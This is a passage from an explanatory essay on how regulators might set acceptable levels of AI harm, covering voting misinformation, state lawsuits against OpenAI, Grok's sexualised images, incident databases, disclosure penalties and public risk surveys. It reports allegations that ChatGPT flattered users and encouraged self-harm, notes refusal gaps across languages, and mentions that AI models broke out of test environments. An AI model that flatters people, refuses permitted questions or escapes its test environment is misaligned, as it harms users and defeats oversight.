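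The researchers measured the potential for harm because they usually could not see what users did afterwards. They found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A regulator who relied on complaints would therefore miss many of the conversations that most concern the researchers.

### Wrong answers about voting

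Errors about voting are easier to measure because the right answers are public. Before the US midterm elections, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported a test of seven AI services in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of all the answers could have made someone miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

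In a nonprofit's test, Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. According to McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on Claude's website.

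Measured error rates depend on whether omissions and refusals count as errors. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated, a figure that includes omissions as well as mistakes. In the October report, the services gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A rule that penalised only wrong answers could widen that gap, because a company can always avoid a wrong answer by refusing to answer.

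A risk target would suit this kind of harm. An election authority could publish a set of test questions, decide which errors count, and set limits on both errors and refusals. It could then repeat the test every week in several languages. If 1 million voters each asked one question and 5.9% of the answers could mislead them, 59,000 voters would be at risk. Nobody knows how many of them would act on the answer without checking it.

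### What the states accuse OpenAI of

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to hurt themselves or others. The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change the product, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict self-improving AI unless the developer can show that the AI shares human values. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

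The lawsuits rely on consumer protection laws, and a central accusation is that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and did not adequately disclose risks it knew about. A company could lose such a case even if its product rarely hurt anyone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* that OpenAI points to parental controls and other protections for teenagers, and says that no system is perfect. That is a good reply to a demand for zero harm, but it does not answer the charge that the company described the remaining risk misleadingly.

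The litigation could also reveal nonpublic information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that public databases lack the activity logs and system details that investigators need to work out why an AI system failed. Developers can collect these for their own products, and they know how many people use each version of a model, which outsiders would need to calculate a failure rate. A coalition of state attorneys general was already requesting information from OpenAI in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

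Even complete logs would not show what happened to users after they closed the app. To find out whether a chatbot raises the suicide rate, researchers would have to link its records to health data, with strong privacy protection, and compare similar people who used different versions.

### Sexual images and the case for zero tolerance

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based the estimate for children on roughly 100 images in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone could move it by about 20% in either direction.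 Some of the 3 million images may have been legal.

X first limited Grok's image-editing feature to paying users and then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. British, European and Californian authorities opened investigations, and the EU later banned AI systems that make such images.

The case for zero tolerance is strongest for child abuse images and sexual images of real people who have not consented, because these have no legitimate use for a regulator to weigh against the harm. Each image can hurt an identifiable person. An investigator can often prove a violation from the image itself, whereas linking a suicide to a chatbot may take years of litigation. A prosecutor needs only one illegal image, so the uncertainty in the Grok estimate matters little to a prosecution.

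The case for zero tolerance is weaker for developers of ordinary image generators, who may be unable to stop every attempt at misuse. The EU requires only adequate safeguards from them. In the US, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A regulator can check compliance with the removal rule by comparing the times of the request and the removal.

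A tester who gets a model to produce a child abuse image while checking its safeguards may be committing a crime. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups to run such tests. Companies would still need to monitor real use, because even a long test that produces no illegal images cannot rule out rare failures.

### What incident reports leave out

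Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI, mostly from the news. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that reports can rise because the technology has become more dangerous, more people are using it, or journalists are paying more attention. If reports double while use triples, the risk per use may have fallen by a third.

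Driverless cars are unusual among AI systems because California requires companies to report both collisions and mileage. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the number of people who had bookmarked popular deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub. This is a poor measure of use because a person can bookmark the software without using it, or use it to make thousands of deepfakes.

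Many AI harms never reach an incident database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six steps a harm must pass to get there. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The people who run the database then have to pick up the report and judge it relevant. If 90% of driverless-car crashes pass each step, 53% end up in the database. If only 30% of cases of harmful mental-health advice pass each step, fewer than 1 in 1,000 do. The database could then contain more crashes than cases of harmful advice, even if the advice hurt hundreds of times as many people.

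Slow harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that its sources favour sudden and alarming events over problems such as growing dependence on a chatbot. Percentages from these collections are also easy to misread. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) found delusions in 55% of 185 reports of harm. That figure covers only people who came forward or whom others wrote about, so it doesn't measure how common delusions are among chatbot users.

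The counts also don't rank companies by safety. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company except Alphabet, but both have enormous user bases and attract heavy press coverage. Openness can make a company look worse too. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, notes that companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible in its records, while working safeguards seldom generate a report.

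Abraham and colleagues suggest that expert panels should judge what stage a type of harm has reached, much as health agencies do in an epidemic. A panel might decide that deepfake fraud is growing faster than the use of deepfake software and nobody has it under control. That judgment could justify new reporting duties or audits, but it is too imprecise to show whether one company has exceeded a numerical limit.

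### Whether penalties discourage disclosure

Heavy penalties give companies a reason to hide incidents. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine over its reports. A paper from the California State Assembly lists Cruise as the only company to lose both its permit to test without a human operator and its permit to offer a service.

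One case cannot show how often companies hide incidents, and nobody has measured how penalties affect disclosure by AI developers, but the incentive is simple to calculate. Suppose a company expects to pay P if it reports an incident. If it hides the incident, investigators find out with probability q, and the company then pays P plus an extra fine F. Reporting is cheaper only if q × (P + F) is greater than P, so F must exceed P × (1 − q)/q. If P is $1 million and investigators discover one in five hidden incidents, F must exceed $4 million. If they discover one in 100, F must exceed $99 million.

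Injury crashes are comparatively hard to hide because they produce witnesses, police reports and insurance claims. A dangerous conversation with a chatbot may leave no evidence outside the company's servers and the user's account, so the chance of detection is probably much lower. A regulator could raise it by inspecting random samples of logs and protecting employees who report problems.

It could also reduce P for companies that come forward. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if no accident or crime was involved. An AI regulator could make a similar offer for near misses and for faults that a company finds itself, and keep its heaviest penalties for concealment. The offer should not remove a victim's right to sue or the regulator's power to restrict a dangerous system, because a company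 that reports a shared fault still has to fix it.

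## What people say they will accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate how much risk people accept from the risks they already live with. He compared deaths per hour of exposure in activities people choose, such as skiing and hunting, with those from hazards they can hardly avoid, such as electric power. He concluded that for a similar benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk when they choose it. HSE makes a much smaller allowance for choice, setting its upper limit on risk for workers, who have some say over where they work, at only ten times its limit for the public.

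People may put up with a hazard only because they don't know about it or can't escape it, so in 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly how much risk they would accept. They surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, and their spouses in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies. Participants wanted stricter limits on risks that people do not choose. Other qualities also mattered, and most of them reflected how much dread a hazard inspires or how unfamiliar it is. When researchers repeated the survey almost 40 years later with a more diverse group of Americans, the ranking of risks had barely changed, though dread had become more influential.

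In this research, League members thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, yet they rated it the riskiest, and many expected an enormous death toll in a bad year. They would probably see the biology model the same way. The assistant has the same expected toll as the biology model, but it is familiar and its users choose it.

Slovic and his colleagues later questioned Starr's view of choice, according to *Facts and Fears* (2009), a blog summary of their work. Hazards that people don't choose are often also the ones that can kill many at once, so the two are easy to confuse. The difference matters for an AI system that decides which hospital patients to treat first, because patients don't choose the system, but any harm usually falls on one patient at a time.

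### Paying extra to reach zero

People will often pay more to eliminate a small risk than to reduce a large one by a greater amount. Psychologists call this zero-risk bias. In a 1987 experiment, Viscusi, Magat and Huber asked parents about a $10 insecticide that caused 15 poisonings for every 10,000 bottles sold. The parents would pay an extra $2.38 to reduce the number to 5, but $8.09 to reduce it to zero. So they valued preventing the last five poisonings at $5.71, more than twice what they would pay to prevent the first ten.

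Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993) found a similar pattern with two waste sites, one causing eight cancers a year and the other four. Two of the clean-up plans prevented six cancers each. A third prevented only five but made the site causing four completely safe, and 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the plans that prevented six.

The parents' answers are easier to defend, because a parent who buys a perfectly safe product can stop worrying about it and leave it in an unlocked cupboard. That defence doesn't apply to the third clean-up plan if the figures are right, since under that plan one more person gets cancer each year. But people who distrust official figures may still prefer zero, because it's easier to check that a site has gone than that it causes two cancers instead of four.

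Polls about AI can elicit the same preference. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters and found that 86% wanted a "guaranteed" off switch for the most powerful systems. That shows strong support for being able to shut AI down, but it doesn't show how much voters would pay to raise a switch's reliability from 99% to 99.99%, and no engineer could honestly promise 100%.

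### When a jury sees the calculation

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fuel-tank fire badly burned six people. The jurors had seen a 1973 memo in which a company engineer multiplied 500 deaths a year from such fires by $200,000 each, then divided the total by 41 million cars to get about $2.40 per car. A judge later reduced the award to about $1.1 billion.

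The economist Kip Viscusi tested whether such calculations make juries harsher. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), he gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service short accounts of a car company that had decided against a safety improvement. Doing a cost-benefit analysis did not protect the company and could increase its punishment. Companies that put a higher value on life also faced larger awards, even though a higher value leads a company to adopt more safety measures. Viscusi suggested that jurors used the company's figure as a starting point and then chose an award large enough to get the company's attention.

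Participants in this experiment did not sit through a trial, so real juries may behave differently. The participants may also have been punishing the company for knowing about the danger rather than for doing the calculations. The law often treats someone who knowingly causes harm more severely than someone who is careless.

People can be blamed for even considering such a trade-off. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) described a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital $1 million. People thought less of an administrator who saved the boy after long thought than of one who saved him immediately.

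An AI developer that writes down an acceptable number of deaths therefore takes a legal risk. Suppose the assistant's owner installs the basic filter and records that it rejected the enhanced one, which would have prevented ten more deaths a year but failed an ordinary cost-benefit test. A bereaved family's lawyer could tell the jury that the company had decided in advance to let ten people die each year. Anthropic drew a similar reaction when its draft federal bill appeared to require a threat to more than 50 people before the government could block a model.

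This is a serious problem for ALARP, because inspectors need to see why a company rejected each safeguard. If a document explaining those decisions could cost the company billions in court, its lawyers will advise it to write something vague or skip the calculation. Expected-loss ceilings create the same incentive.

Legislators could reduce the problem by setting the value of a life and the permitted ratio of cost to benefit. A company would then apply a public rule instead of putting its own price on its customers' lives. Legislators could also bar punitive damages for any decision that the company fully disclosed to the regulator and the regulator approved. Victims should still receive compensation, and a company that exaggerated its costs should lose the protection.

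### How much safer driverless cars have to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people in China whether different levels of traffic risk were acceptable. Some participants judged human-driven cars and others judged driverless ones. Driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for people to tolerate them as readily. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than that of current traffic.

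By that standard, Waymo's safety record would be tolerable but well short of what many people hope for. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe. The comparison is rough because it applies a Chinese survey to American crashes.

People demand that self-driving cars be much safer than human drivers partly because they overestimate their own driving. In three studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that people tend to believe they drive better than average. Someone who thinks they are twice as safe as the average driver will see a self-driving car that is 50% safer than average as less safe than their own driving. Participants also distrusted algorithms as such, and both attitudes proved hard to change.

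But people can have good reasons for wanting more than a small improvement. A driver can slow down in the rain, whereas a passenger in a robotaxi has to trust the company. An average improvement can also hide new dangers for particular people. If driverless cars halved total deaths but killed twice as many cyclists, a cyclist could fairly object.

### How much risk of an AI catastrophe

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American specialists on how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. It defined a catastrophe as AI killing more than 10 million people by 2050. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey that asked 933 Australians about different trade-offs. Public First polled Americans online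 for *Politico* about falling behind other countries. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, reported the poll's results in Chinese.

| Survey | What the question offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, US specialists | The benefits of AI leadership, at some risk of catastrophe | 35% set their limit below 1%, 26% at 5% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name one |
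| Noetel, Australian public | A solution to climate change and 20 more years of life, at a 1% risk of catastrophe | Half refused |
| Noetel, Australian public | A 10-year delay in advanced AI that cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| Sputnik, US public | Safer AI, if the US falls behind other countries | 43% found this acceptable, while 37% would take the risk in order to lead |

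The American specialists disagreed widely, and 12% of them would accept a risk of 20% or more. The most widely reported finding was that 61% put the actual risk at or above their own limit. The survey's press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), did not mention that this percentage covers only the 56 people who answered both questions. The 61% also includes the 16% whose estimate and limit fell in the same range. Someone in that group could have put the risk at 2% and their limit at 4%, so only 45% of the 56, about 25 people, clearly put the risk above their own limit.

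The researchers recruited specialists through professional contacts and warn that the sample may include too many people who already considered AI important. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. But the survey closed before the public learned in July and August 2026 that several AI models had broken out of their test environments. That news might have made respondents more cautious.

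The Australian survey also found that 94% of people expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts aviation's risk at 1 death per 30 million flights, or about 150 deaths a year. The assistant would meet that standard on total deaths, because it causes 100 a year. It would fail on the rate, because it causes one death per 10 million conversations, three times aviation's rate per flight. A regulator would have to choose one of these comparisons before enforcing "as safe as flying".

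Noetel claims that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. Taken literally, that means about 600,000 deaths a year, which AI does not cause today. The figure appears to come from converting forecasters' estimates of a possible catastrophe into a yearly average. That is a legitimate expected-loss calculation, but it doesn't show that Australians would want the law to treat a small chance of catastrophe like a steady toll of plane crashes.

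Experts can forecast AI risks, but finding out which risks people will accept requires asking them. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 AI specialists, who thought that 5 of 24 types of AI risk were each more than 10% likely to be catastrophic even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Neil Thompson of MIT, whose group helped run the study, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would not tolerate such risks. His argument is reasonable, but its limit on acceptable risk comes from other industries. The survey also counted financial and social disasters as catastrophes, so its results aren't comparable with estimates of 10 million deaths.

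People's fears do not always determine their priorities. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to move them to act, and warnings about extinction the least.

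Surveys about everyday harms seldom produce a number a regulator could use. Respondents in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) rated the severity of the risks in a scenario about using AI to resolve legal disputes at 3.02 out of 5, but that score can't be converted into a maximum rate of wrong answers.

### Mistakes to correct or values to respect

Many economists regard these preferences as mistakes. Zeckhauser and Viscusi's *Risk Within Reason* points out that people struggle to tell a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, although the second is 100 times as large. If officials follow such judgments, they may spend heavily on rare disasters and neglect common dangers. Linnerooth-Bayer's *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (1993) discusses this criticism and notes that most early deaths do not occur in collective disasters. On this view, a regulator should explain the numbers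 and then minimise expected loss.

The other reading is that people care about things expected loss leaves out, such as whether the victims agreed to the risk, whether the people in danger also get the benefits, and whether someone knowingly let them die. Suppose one AI system kills 100 of its own users a year and another kills 100 bystanders. The expected loss is the same, but the bystanders have a complaint the users lack. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979), in *Rating the risks*, warned that laws may be ineffective or even counterproductive if they ignore how people think about risk.

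Both readings are partly right, and researchers can sometimes separate them by checking whether people keep a preference after getting better information. If a man wants a much safer robotaxi only because he overrates his own driving, an accurate record of his driving should change his mind, but if he objects because the company profits while pedestrians bear the risk, more crash statistics won't address his objection. The waste-site result looks mostly like a mistake, while the demand for stricter limits on imposed risks looks mostly like a value. Jurors' anger at cost-benefit analysis combines the two. It is reasonable to blame a company for knowingly exposing people to danger, but not to punish it more because it placed a higher value on their lives.

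A regulator can respect these values without adopting zero tolerance. It could set a stricter limit for bystanders than for users, as HSE does for the public compared with workers, or require companies to share the benefits with the people they endanger. An expected-loss standard could also count a bystander's death as two deaths. But somebody would have to choose that weight, and averaging survey answers would be a poor way to choose it.

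### Whose agreement counts

Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that researchers could identify a single "socially acceptable" level of risk. The problem is worse for AI catastrophes because the relevant probabilities are so small. The biology model's 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of disaster adds up to about 0.02% by 2050. A specialist who would accept "below 1%" might allow that risk or insist on one thousands of times smaller.

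Answers may also depend on whether people notice what they would give up. In the online discussion *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, a researcher on an earlier Australian survey said it was unclear whether making the trade-offs more obvious in the questions would have changed the answers. The later survey did ask about specific trade-offs, but respondents had to assume that the stated probabilities and benefits were accurate.

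A majority also cannot consent on everyone's behalf. If half of Australians would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe, the other half would still be exposed to it, along with people in other countries and children too young to answer. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) calls for democratic deliberation on how much harm to human life is acceptable. A legislature could ask a randomly selected panel of citizens to spend several days on a real decision, such as whether to allow the biology model when it might also prevent a natural pandemic. The panel could question experts and hear from people who would bear the risk. Its members would still be choosing for others, but unlike poll respondents, they would have to give reasons.
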